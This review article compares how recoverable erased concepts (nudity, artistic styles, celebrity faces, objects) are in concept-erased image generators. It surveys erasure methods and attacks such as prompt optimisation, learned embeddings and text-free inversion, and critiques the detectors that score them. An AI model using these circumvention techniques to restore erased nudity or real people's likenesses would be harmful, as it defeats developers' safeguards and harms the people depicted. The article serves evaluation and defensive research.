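# How recoverability differs across nudity, artistic styles, identities and objects in concept-erased image generators

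## Concept erasure and the attacks that test it

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these models on enormous collections of captioned images from the internet, so the models also learn to produce things that some people would rather they didn't, such as nude bodies, a living painter's style or a film star's face. Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or its sampling, so that it stops producing one chosen concept while the rest of its output stays much the same. Researchers have mostly used it on four types of concept: nudity, artistic styles, the identities of real people, and classes of object.

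Retraining a model on filtered data takes a lot of computing and removes unwanted content only partly. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0, a public model trained on filtered images, at 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 test prompts, that model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the older version 1.4. Filtering finished images takes little computing, but anyone who has the code can switch the filter off. Erasure seemed to avoid both problems, and Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The same year, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) recovered concepts erased by seven methods, all those they knew of for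 Stable Diffusion, without altering any weights. The remaining question is how recoverable an erased concept is, meaning how readily someone can make it appear again without changing the erased model's weights.

### From noise and text to an image

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computation. An autoencoder first learns to compress pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and to expand latents back into pictures. A second network, the denoiser, then learns to predict the random noise mixed into latents. To make an image, the sampler starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise in the latent and the sampler subtracts a little of that estimate. When the latent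 is clean, commonly after fifty steps in this literature, the autoencoder's decoder expands it into a picture.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022, *An Image is Worth One Word*). Further layers turn these vectors into the text embedding that guides the denoiser.

The text embedding reaches the image through the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes clearly. Each location in the half-formed image supplies a query vector. Each token's embedding $c$ supplies a key, $W_k c$, and a value, $W_v c$, where $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value flows into the location, which is how the word "truck"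 shapes the patch of image where a truck is forming.

The denoiser's other layers, including self-attention, never receive the text directly and relate parts of the image to one another. Gandikota and colleagues illustrated this with two similar pictures of cars generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention contributed to the car's features either way. The ability to draw a thing therefore seems to lie partly outside the layers that link it to its name, and this causes much of the trouble with erasure.

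One more piece of machinery matters, because two of the erasure methods below turn it around. At each step the sampler runs the denoiser both with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $c$ is now the embedding of the whole prompt, and $s$ sets how strongly the prompt influences the generated image. This technique is called classifier-free guidance.

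### Four families of erasure

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the standard example of erasure by fine-tuning, that is, by a short spell of further training. It needs no images, only the name of the concept. Gandikota and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model, whose predictions carry a star below, and train a second copy so that its prediction for the concept's name $c$ matches

$$\epsilon^{*}(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^{*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon^{*}(z_t)]$$

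where $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure. The bracket is the one from guidance with its sign reversed, so naming the concept now pushes the image away from it. There are two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and its inventors recommend it for named artistic styles, since the erasure then acts when the artist's name is in the prompt and barely disturbs other painters. ESD-u trains the remaining layers, and they recommend it for nudity and objects, which ought to disappear whether or not the prompt mentions them. When they used ESD-u on Van Gogh, it stripped aspects of his style from other artists' work too.

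Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training at all. It replaces the cross-attention matrices with new ones, $W$, that minimise

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

The set $E$ holds the concepts to erase, $P$ holds those to preserve, and $v_i^{*}$ is the output that an erased name should produce after the edit. Gandikota and colleagues use the old matrix's output for the word "art" when erasing an artist, and its output for an empty prompt when erasing nudity. Because this is a least-squares problem, a single formula gives the exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of image quality on which lower is better, rose only from 14.49 to 15.09 when 100 artists were erased, but reached 72.40 when 500 were.

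*Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD; Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers the sampler. Besides the predictions with and without the prompt, the denoiser makes a third prediction from a written description of the unwanted content. The sampler moves away from this third prediction wherever the prompt would lead towards it. Steering can begin after the first few steps to preserve the image's overall composition. Anyone who runs the code can delete the steering term, so tests of SLD have to assume that it stays on.

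Adversarial training makes the attack part of the erasure process. AdvUnlearn, introduced by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternates between searching for a prompt that brings the concept back and ESD-style training against that prompt. Compared with plain ESD on nudity, a naive version of this method cut the share of successful attacks from 73% to 43% but worsened FID from 18.2 to 26.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a set of ordinary prompts on which the new model must match the original, and trained the text encoder instead of the denoiser. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two-stage loop across a group of later methods, some of which train the denoiser.

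These choices complicate any comparison between concept types. Erasing a style with ESD-x changes different parts of the model than erasing nudity with ESD-u. In UCE's own experiments, the artist edits included a list of other artists to preserve, but the object edits had no such list. If styles and objects then return at different rates, the difference may be due entirely to how they were erased.

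The evidence is also limited by its age, since most of what is known about recovery by concept type comes from a single model from 2022. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses ESD and UCE as baselines, but the two methods do not transfer equally well to newer generators. UCE works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), whereas *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3.

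### The four concept types

An object class is the simplest case. The object occupies a region of the picture and has a common name, which prompts for it normally include. Researchers usually draw on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes such as church, garbage truck and tench (a freshwater fish).

An identity is the likeness of a particular person, in practice a celebrity. Pham and colleagues used Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. An identity also has a name and appears in a specific part of the picture, but the eraser has to remove one face without damaging faces in general, which requires more precision than removing garbage trucks from a street. Researchers test identities less than any other type of concept. AdvUnlearn's evaluation covers nudity, styles and objects but not faces, and several of the main attack papers also leave faces out.

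An artistic style also has a name, usually the artist's, but it has no specific location in the image, because brushwork and palette cover the whole canvas whatever the picture shows. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of erasure methods, includes styles for this reason, to test the methods on a global feature rather than a local one.

Nudity differs from styles, identities and objects in how people prompt for it. Ren and colleagues class it as a general concept, along with violence and other harms, and class celebrities, objects and styles as specific concepts. They could prompt for a specific concept by inserting its name into four sentence templates. For nudity they had to collect 4,518 prompts from existing sources, because people ask for it in many ways and often without any word that refers to it. Whether nudity is also diffuse inside the model is a separate claim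 that needs its own evidence. The usual source of such prompts is I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that Schramowski and colleagues released with SLD. "A photo of a church" produces a church nearly every time, but most I2P prompts produce nudity only occasionally even in the unmodified model, so an erasure method can score well on them while doing little.

Nudity differs from a tench mainly in concept breadth, which is how many distinct words, scenes and visual forms count as instances of the concept. Breadth also varies within a type. Churches come in more shapes than garbage trucks do, and some painters changed their style several times. Concepts of the same type presumably vary as much in how often they appeared in the training images. Either property could explain differences in recoverability that seem to come from whether a concept is a "style" or an "object".

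### Three kinds of test

Every test reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which a detector finds the erased concept in the output under attack. ASR means little without the pre-attack rate, the share of cases in which the erased model already shows the concept on the original prompts. Later comparisons need normalised recovery, which also accounts for how often the original model produced the concept. The tests differ in what they vary and in how much access to the model they assume.

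Prompt optimisation alters the wording of a prompt until the erased model generates the target again. The usual method is UnlearnDiffAtk, from *To Generate or Not?* by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023). It requires the erased model's weights and one image of the target, which need not match the prompt exactly. A rival method also requires the original, unerased model, while some others do not need the erased model's weights. Whichever method is used, the resulting prompt is text that anyone could type, so this test is the closest to what an ordinary user might do.

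A learned embedding is an input that need not correspond to any existing word. Gal and colleagues developed the technique so that people could put their own cat or teapot into generated pictures. They froze the model and fitted one new input vector, which acts like an invented word, to three to five photographs. Pham and colleagues used this to test erased models. Their tester has the weights, knows which erasure method was used, can find example images and has a fair amount of computing power. The tester may not change the weights, because fine-tuning on enough examples would restore almost anything. They suspected that erasure amounts to input filtering, in which the model no longer responds to the concept's familiar name but can still produce the concept from other inputs in the same space.

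Pham and colleagues tested whether a fitted embedding could teach a model a concept it had never learned. They compared concepts that were well represented in the training data with others that probably were not, and trained small models on handwritten digits with and without one of the classes. In both experiments, fitting worked much worse for what the model had not learned. Recovering a concept with a fitted embedding is therefore decent evidence that something survived the erasure, but weaker evidence that anyone could reach it with a typed prompt.

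*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses text-free inversion, which runs the erased model's sampling backwards from an image of the target, with an empty prompt, to find the starting noise that leads to that image. It then runs the model forwards from this noise and checks whether the concept reappears. The tester needs the erased model, a target image and control over the starting noise. Xiang and colleagues interpret success as proof that visual knowledge persists after the link to the text has gone.

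That reading is probably too strong. Their main experiments include no control on a concept the model never learned, and because the procedure starts from a finished picture, some of the output may depend more on that picture than on what the model retained. The test is even easier to pass against AdvUnlearn, which retrains only the text encoder. With an empty prompt, the tester is using something very close to the original denoiser, so a high score was to be expected.

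A concept that does not return under any prompt found by a search can still return through a fitted vector, and a single table of success rates can easily hide this difference between tests. The type of concept may also matter. Nudity has many names and forms, so it should leave more routes to recovery than a fish does, while a style that the model links mostly to its artist's name might disappear when that name is erased. But researchers also use different erasure variants, test prompts and detectors for different types of concept, so a comparison must account for these differences to show whether the type predicts recovery.

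## How recovery is detected for nudity, styles, faces and objects

Tests of erased models produce thousands of images, so researchers mostly score them with software, using a different tool for each concept type. When Zhang and colleagues tested UnlearnDiffAtk, they scored nudity with the NudeNet detector, styles with a classifier trained on paintings and objects with a classifier trained on photographs. Pham and colleagues scored identities with a celebrity recogniser from GIPHY. These four tools make different mistakes and differ in how often they recognise the concept in the original model's images, so a 40% success rate may mean quite different amounts of recovery for a style and for a face.

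### Nudity

NudeNet draws boxes around the body parts it finds in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researcher decides which labels count as nudity and how high the confidence must be, and an image counts as nude if at least one box qualifies.

Researchers have not settled on a threshold for NudeNet. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX.1-dev, a newer and larger generator, to match earlier work on each model. It also uses two versions of NudeNet, one with four qualifying labels and the other with six, depending on the set of test prompts. Its scores are comparable only within each table. *GEM* (2026) scores images at 0.6 but censors the images it prints at 0.2 as a precaution. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses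 0.8 because NudeNet produces too many false positives at lower thresholds.

The choice of body parts can matter more than the threshold. Gandikota and colleagues counted nine of NudeNet's sixteen labels, all for exposed parts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also counts nine labels, including feet, armpits and belly, at a threshold of 0.6. By that standard, an image of a clothed person with exposed feet can count as a failure to erase nudity.

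*ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down detections by body part and shows how much the measured reduction in nudity depends on which parts are counted. Its base model is an autoregressive generator, which builds an image from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet made 1,042 detections in the base model's images, and 711 of them were armpits, bellies or feet. UCE cut the total by 38%, to 646. But when armpits, bellies and feet are excluded, the count rose from 331 to 358 under UCE.

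*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reviewed 1,800 detected items by hand and reports that NudeNet-style detection has low accuracy, with both missed nudity and false alarms. The problem may be worse on newer generators. *TEA* (2026) scored the same images from the original FLUX.1-dev with two detectors. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model built to judge whether images are safe, flagged 11.5%. This is probably because FLUX produces sharper, more realistic skin, which could set off a body-part detector more easily. LlavaGuard may miss some nudity, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two figures, or even outside them.

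### The VisualErase audit

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), from the team behind TINA, provides the most detailed comparison. Its erasure method, also named VisualErase, trains a model on pairs of images, one showing the concept and one with the concept edited out. The team attacked their nudity-erased model with UnlearnDiffAtk and with TINA+, a successor to their text-free inversion test. Using NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45, they measured a success rate of 30.5% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 19.5% for TINA+. When they counted only images with recognisable explicit anatomy, the rate was zero for both attacks. The images NudeNet flagged included blurred patches, men's torsos, clothed people, suits of armour and puppets.

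For this check, an image counts as a recovery only if female breasts, genitals, the anus or bare buttocks are visibly recognisable. Bare skin, a male chest or underwear is not enough, and anatomy hidden by clothing, cropping or heavy blur does not count either. To apply the rule automatically, Xiang and colleagues put two yes-or-no questions to LlavaGuard, one about anatomy and one about whether the composition as a whole is nude. For each question they take a margin $m$, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". They also take $s$, NudeNet's highest confidence for any of the relevant body parts. An image is positive if

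$$m_{\text{anatomy}} \ge 1.0,\quad m_{\text{composition}} \ge 1.64,\quad \text{and}\quad (m_{\text{anatomy}} \ge 2.5 \ \text{ or } \ s \ge 0.70)$$

They chose these cut-offs on 83 images with clear-cut labels, without using information about which model or attack produced each image, and then kept them fixed. On those images, the rule detected 15 of the 19 positives and flagged none of the 64 negatives.

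The calibration set is small, so detecting 15 out of 19 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 57% to 91%, and no false alarms in 64 images is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. The rule probably does somewhat worse on new images, since the team fitted the cut-offs to these ones. Keeping only clear-cut labels also excluded the borderline images, on which two detectors are most likely to disagree. The rule also suits VisualErase, the method it was written to evaluate, because VisualErase sometimes responds to a nudity prompt with a censor-like blur, which the rule counts as successful erasure.

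Even so, these limits can't easily explain the gap. NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases under UnlearnDiffAtk. If the rule misses 21% of real recoveries, as it did in calibration, it would miss three out of three about 1% of the time. Most of the 36 were therefore almost certainly false alarms, at least by this definition of nudity.

The comparison also changes the results for other models. The table gives success rates as percentages. SalUn is a fine-tuning method that changes only the weights that most influence the concept.

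| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk: NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk: recognisable anatomy | TINA+: NudeNet | TINA+: recognisable anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 39.8 | 100.0 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 76.1 | 5.6 | 86.4 | 39.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 44.9 |
| SalUn | 13.4 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 30.5 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

For ESD, the stricter anatomy check removes more than 90% of the apparent success of optimised prompts but only about half of the apparent success of text-free inversion. The choice of detector therefore affects how attacks compare, and it can also change how erasure methods rank. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet puts VisualErase behind AdvUnlearn and SalUn, while the anatomy check puts all three within one percentage point. The comparison between methods is only approximate, because the UnlearnDiffAtk percentages for ESD, AdvUnlearn and SalUn are consistent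 with a total of 142 prompts, while VisualErase's are consistent with 118.

### How false alarms inflate a low rate

A detector with a fixed error rate distorts low success rates much more than high ones. Let $p$ be the true share of images that show the concept, $t$ the share of those images that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

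$$tp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 15% of clean images. If the concept truly returns in 2% of images, the measured rate is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.15 \times 98\% = 16.5\%$, about eight times too high. If it returns in 60% of images, the measured rate is $54\% + 6\% = 60\%$, which is correct. A strong erasure method therefore appears much less effective than it is, while the measured rate for a weak one is roughly accurate. If nudity detectors raise more false alarms than face detectors, well-erased nudity will also seem easier to recover than a well-erased face, even when neither comes back.

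A researcher also can't measure $f$ once and subtract it everywhere, because attacks push models into producing strange images that confuse detectors. NudeNet flagged only 1.7% of the VisualErase model's outputs on ordinary prompts, but 30.5% under UnlearnDiffAtk.

Repeated attempts make false detections more likely. If an attack counts as successful when any one of 30 attempts triggers the detector, and each clean image has an independent 2% chance of triggering it, the attack will "succeed" about 45% of the time without recovering anything. Zhang and colleagues found that adding random text to prompts, with as many tries as their optimised attack had steps, raised ESD's nudity rate from 20.4% to 57.8%. Some of that increase is surely real, since each new prompt gives the model another chance to produce nudity, but false detections would also raise the rate.

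### Styles

Zhang and colleagues classify styles with a vision transformer, an image-recognition network, which they fine-tuned on the WikiArt collection of paintings to choose among 129 classes. An attack on a model with Van Gogh's style erased succeeds under the top-1 rule if "Van Gogh" is the classifier's first choice, and under the top-3 rule if it is among the first three. They added the top-3 rule because the top-1 rule seemed to reject images that did look like Van Gogh's work.

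The two rules can give very different scores for the same model. Before any attack, a model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased with Ablating Concepts, a fine-tuning method that replaces a concept with a broader or similar one, scored 12% under top-1 and 52% under top-3. ESD scored 2% and 16%, and UCE 62% and 78%. Neither rule is obviously right, since Van Gogh's style has no sharp boundary, and top-3 probably admits some images that are merely Post-Impressionist.

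Pham and colleagues instead showed fifty participants five real works by an artist alongside a test image and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the styles matched. This is closer to what an artist would care about, but the average rating can't be converted into a success rate without deciding what rating counts as a match.

### Faces

The GIPHY detector finds a face and ranks names from a fixed list of celebrities. It works well on images from unmodified models. Pham and colleagues measured 90.2% for Brad Pitt and 91.6% for Angelina Jolie, and Xiang and colleagues measured 100% for Taylor Swift, counting a match only when her name ranked first.

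The GIPHY detector makes mistakes when the true rate is close to zero. After erasing Swift with VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues recorded success rates of 4% to 8% under three prompt attacks. They printed all eight images behind those figures and judged that none looked like her, though they left the automatic rates in their results. These errors are much smaller than NudeNet's. The team also used the detector to construct and check the images that trained the erased model, so the model may have learned to avoid what this particular detector recognises. A second face recogniser would be a fairer test.

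### Objects

Researchers usually detect objects with ResNet-50, a network that assigns each image to one of the thousand classes in the ImageNet dataset. Pham and colleagues generated 500 images of each Imagenette class and counted how often ResNet-50 ranked the correct class first. The original model scored 99.3% for French horns, 79.6% for both churches and tench, and 68.6% for chain saws, but only 6.4% for cassette players. This low score could mean either that Stable Diffusion draws cassette players badly or that ResNet-50 labels good pictures of them as cassettes or tape players, which are separate ImageNet classes.

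Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having GPT-4 write fifty prompts for each object and confirming that the original model could produce the object from them. Their attack results are therefore easier to interpret but harder to compare with Pham and colleagues' results, because the two sets of prompts have different baselines.

ResNet-50 must also assign every image to one of its thousand classes, even when none fits, and the WikiArt classifier has the same weakness. Xiang and colleagues found that ResNet-50 frequently labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and generic fish as tench, so they gave no success rates for their tench experiment. Li and colleagues tested for objects with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, so their success rates for churches and tench aren't on the same scale as those from ResNet-50 either.

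Using one model to judge every type of concept does not make the raw recovery rates comparable. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, used LLaVA, a general vision-language model, to score erasures from FLUX.1-Schnell. On the unmodified generator, LLaVA found the requested concept in 100% of images for objects and for fictional characters, but in only 37% for artistic styles. FLUX may have learned less about styles, as the researchers suspected, or LLaVA may apply a stricter threshold to them. In both cases, a style that returned completely would still score only 37%.

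### Normalised recovery

Normalised recovery corrects for these different starting points. It measures how much of the drop caused by erasure an attack has reversed:

$$R = \frac{a - e}{o - e}$$

Here $o$ is the original model's rate, $e$ is the erased model's rate before the attack and $a$ is its rate under attack. A value of 0 means that the attack recovered nothing, and 1 means that it restored the original rate. All three rates must be measured with the same prompts, detector and threshold. Zhang and colleagues count prompts that already produced the concept before the attack in their success rate, which is why subtracting $e$ matters.

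Suppose that the original model shows a celebrity on 95% of prompts and a painter's style on 50%. Erasure reduces both to 5%, and an attack then raises the celebrity to 59% and the style to 32%. Normalised recovery is the same for the celebrity ($54/90 = 0.6$) and the style ($27/45 = 0.6$), although the celebrity looks almost twice as recoverable when judged by raw rates.

The measure can also cancel out detector errors. If $t$ and $f$ are the same for all three sets of images, every measured rate equals $f + (t-f)p$. The subtractions remove $f$ and the division removes $(t-f)$, leaving the true value of $R$. Normalising does not correct a detector that fails mainly on attacked images, however, and the VisualErase audit showed that $f$ can rise sharply under attack. NudeNet's figures for that model are 94.1% for the original, 1.7% after erasure and 30.5% under UnlearnDiffAtk, which give a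 normalised recovery of 0.31. With the recognisable-anatomy check, it is 0.

The ratio $R$ is also meaningless when erasure has barely worked, because its denominator is then close to zero. An example is Forget-Me-Not, a fine-tuning method that weakens the model's attention to a concept's name. In the nudity tests of Xiang and colleagues, the anatomy check gave 35.6% for the original model and 33.9% after Forget-Me-Not, a difference of two images out of 118. One prompt attack then scored 30.5%, giving an $R$ of −2, while TINA+ scored 44.9%, giving about 6.5. The useful finding in such a case is that the concept was never erased.

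A low original rate causes a similar problem. Pham and colleagues used a learned embedding to raise ESD's rate for cassette players from 0.2% to 6.2%. The original model scored only 6.4%, so normalised recovery is 0.97, even though 6.2% alone looks like a failed attack. But the scale from 0 to 1 covers only 31 images out of 500, so a few odd classifications could change the result considerably. Nudity prompts that seldom work on the original model, a weakness Ren and colleagues documented in Six-CD, shrink the denominator in the same way.

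Normalised recovery can exceed 1 when the attack prompts call for nudity more strongly than the prompts given to the original model. Pham and colleagues counted exposed body parts and reported an average of 99.75 for the original model, 26.21 across the seven erased models and 170.93 when they added a learned embedding to the prompts. These figures give a normalised recovery of about 2. The value is high because the embedding added nudity to every prompt, whereas many I2P prompts barely suggest it, and not because the erased models draw nudity better than the original. Running the same attack on the original model would give a fairer value for $o$, provided that the attack works there.

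## Experiments with optimised prompts across concept types

Much of what is known about typed prompts comes from one 2023 experiment. Zhang and colleagues attacked models from which existing methods had erased concepts, using UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, a rival attack that appeared while they were writing. Both attacks add a short string to an existing prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a string that helps the erased model remove noise from a picture of the target concept, while P4D searches for one that makes the erased model's predictions match the original model's.

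Zhang and colleagues tested each method only on the types of target it was meant for, and only ESD and Forget-Me-Not were tested on all three of nudity, style and objects. They used 142 I2P prompts for nudity, 50 prompts for Van Gogh's style and 50 for each of four Imagenette classes. The table gives their results for ESD as percentages of prompts.

| Target | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Blocked prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk opened |
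|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20 | 70 | 76 | 70 |
| Van Gogh (top-1) | 2 | 30 | 32 | 31 |
| Van Gogh (top-3) | 16 | 78 | 76 | 71 |
| Church | 14 | 56 | 60 | 53 |
| Parachute | 4 | 48 | 54 | 52 |
| Tench | 2 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 20 | 24 | 22 |

The last column excludes prompts that produced the target before any attack. For nudity, 29 of the 142 prompts did so with ESD, and the attack succeeded on 79 of the other 113, or 70%. This percentage is the normalised recovery if the original model's rate is taken to be 100%. Yin and colleagues later measured that rate by running UnlearnDiffAtk on unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the same six targets.

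Nudity is the most recoverable target here if Van Gogh's style counts as recovered only when it is the style classifier's top prediction. If it counts whenever it is in the top three, it returns as often as nudity does. Recovery also varies more among the four objects than between the church and nudity. With 50 prompts per object, the gap between the tench and the garbage truck could be chance, but the gap between the church and the garbage truck is too large for that. The order of the four objects is the same under P4D and in the UnlearnDiffAtk figures that Yin and colleagues report for ESD: 68% for the church, 60% for the parachute, 42% for the tench and 30% for the garbage truck.

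Two features of the set-up that might have favoured nudity made little difference. UnlearnDiffAtk could add a longer string to nudity prompts than to the others, but the rate for nudity stayed between 71% and 76% when Zhang and colleagues varied the length. Taking the target picture from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of 1.4 changed the rate by two points each for nudity and for Van Gogh under the top-1 rule, and not at all for the church.

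A more serious worry is that some of the attack's success is due to chance. The random added text that raised ESD's nudity rate to 57.8% made 53 of the blocked prompts produce nudity, compared with 79 for UnlearnDiffAtk, so about two-thirds of the attack's gain on nudity needed no optimisation. A broad concept like nudity may well be easier to produce by chance than a specific object like a fish, in which case much of the gap between nudity and objects is not due to optimisation. These results cannot settle the question, because Zhang and colleagues ran the random-text baseline only for nudity.

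### The same targets under other erasure methods

Objects no longer appear safe when they are erased with Forget-Me-Not. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 96% of prompts for the church, 98% for the garbage truck and 100% for the parachute and the tench, compared with 98% for nudity. The attack therefore recovers the garbage truck on a quarter of prompts or on nearly all of them, depending on the erasure method.

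Part of this failure came before the attack. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, the church still appeared on 52% of ordinary prompts, the parachute on 46%, the tench on 42% and the garbage truck on 40%. Forget-Me-Not blocked the other prompts, about half of the total, but UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the objects on 92% to 100% of those.

The erasure method seems to have barely removed nudity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, tested it without any attack on 200 new nudity prompts and detected nudity in 74% of its images, compared with 75% of the original model's. The 98% result under attack is therefore poor evidence that nudity comes back easily, because there was so little erasure to undo.

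Van Gogh's style shows the same mixture. Under the top-1 rule, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 94% against UCE and 77% against Ablating Concepts, and both figures look like successful attacks. UCE, however, already showed the style on 62% of prompts before the attack, while Ablating Concepts showed it on 12%. Most of UCE's 94% was there from the start, whereas the attack accounts for nearly all of the 77%. (One of the figures must contain a small error, since 77% of 50 prompts is not a whole number.)

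Four methods were tested on Van Gogh with the same prompts, attack and classifier, and their top-1 rates ranged from 32% for ESD to 94% for UCE. This 62-point spread is wider than the 52-point spread across all the targets under ESD (24% to 76%).

### Violence and illegal activity

Violence and illegal activity are broader concepts than nudity, but they were not consistently easier to recover. Zhang and colleagues tested both, using 756 I2P prompts for violence and 727 for illegal activity. Against ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 81% for violence and 85% for illegal activity, compared with 76% for nudity. Against the strongest setting of SLD, it reached 63% for violence, 83% for illegal activity and 82% for nudity. Against Forget-Me-Not, violence (84%) and illegal activity (87%) were both below nudity. P4D gave similar figures throughout.

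The no-attack rates that Yin and colleagues measured, on smaller sets of about a hundred I2P prompts for each target, make these numbers harder to interpret. Without an attack, the unmodified model produced violence on only 43% of prompts and illegal activity on 38%. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, those rates rose to 100% and 97%, so the attack evidently adds violence to prompts that did not strongly call for it. Against ESD, the attack raised violence from 27% to 79% and illegal activity from 29% to 85%. If the baseline is the original model's no-attack rate, normalised recovery for violence is above 3, an absurd value. If the baseline is the original model's rate under attack, recovery is 0.71 for violence and 0.82 for illegal activity. The figure for nudity in the same table is 0.77, so the breadth of the concept makes little difference here.

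Concept type matters far more on models built to resist attack. Yin and colleagues' S-GRACE retrains the text encoder against adversarial inputs, with an extra term that keeps those inputs close in meaning to the target. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it on 13% of prompts for nudity, 38% for violence and 73% for illegal activity. Against R.A.C.E., an earlier method that applies adversarial training to the denoiser, success rates rose in the same order, at 47%, 68% and 80%. Yin and colleagues attribute the higher rates for violence and illegal activity to the more complex meaning of these broader concepts.

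They also erased two very narrow targets, both complete scenes: Mickey Mouse in front of Cinderella's castle, and a flamingo in a snowy mountain landscape. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the original model produced these scenes on 94% and 90% of prompts respectively, while the S-GRACE and R.A.C.E. models produced neither scene on any prompt. Recovery rises with the breadth of the erased concept, from complete scenes through nudity to illegal activity.

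The detectors also become more lenient along the same scale. For the scenes, a vision-language model had to find the whole composition, so an image of Mickey Mouse without the castle presumably counted as a failed attack. For violence and illegal activity, the researchers used Q16, a classifier that decides only whether an image is harmful. An attack on the model with illegal activity erased can therefore succeed by producing a different kind of harmful image. Breadth may still be the main cause, but showing this would require an experiment that holds the detector's strictness constant.

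### Models hardened by adversarial training

Yin and colleagues provide the widest comparison of hardened models. The table gives the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, rounded to the nearest percent, with ESD for reference. The prompts come from the 2023 study, and an attack on Van Gogh's style succeeds only if the classifier ranks Van Gogh first. RECE combines formula-based editing like UCE's with a search for inputs that still produce the erased concept. Receler adds small modules after the cross-attention layers and trains them against adversarial prompts.

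| Erasure method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 80 | 36 | 68 | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| RECE | 65 | 64 | 54 | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| R.A.C.E. | 47 | 4 | 38 | 38 | 14 | 4 |
| Receler | 42 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| S-GRACE | 13 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Nudity has the highest rate in every row, and the most robust methods reduce the rates for styles and objects nearly to zero but leave some nudity recoverable. On this evidence, adversarial training doesn't close the gap between nudity and the other types. P4D also reached higher rates for nudity, with 20% on AdvUnlearn and 15% on S-GRACE, compared with no more than 14% for any style or object on either model.

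The lead is less secure than it looks in the table. Under RECE, Van Gogh's style returns almost exactly as often as nudity, and the rates without an attack are also similar, at 14% and 15%. UCE, whose editing formula RECE builds on, was also weak on Van Gogh in the 2023 study, so editing cross-attention by formula may work poorly for styles.

Receler failed on 27% of nudity prompts before the attack, but on only 2% of parachute prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeded on 21% of the nudity prompts and 35% of the parachute prompts that Receler had blocked. So Receler erased nudity less completely than the parachute, but the nudity it did block was harder to recover. Against AdvUnlearn, the attack succeeded on 15% of the blocked nudity prompts and 12% of the blocked parachute prompts, a difference too small to matter with so few prompts.

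A third attack, Ring-A-Bell, builds its prompts without access to the erased model. Against AdvUnlearn, it succeeded on 17% of nudity prompts and 20% of parachute prompts.

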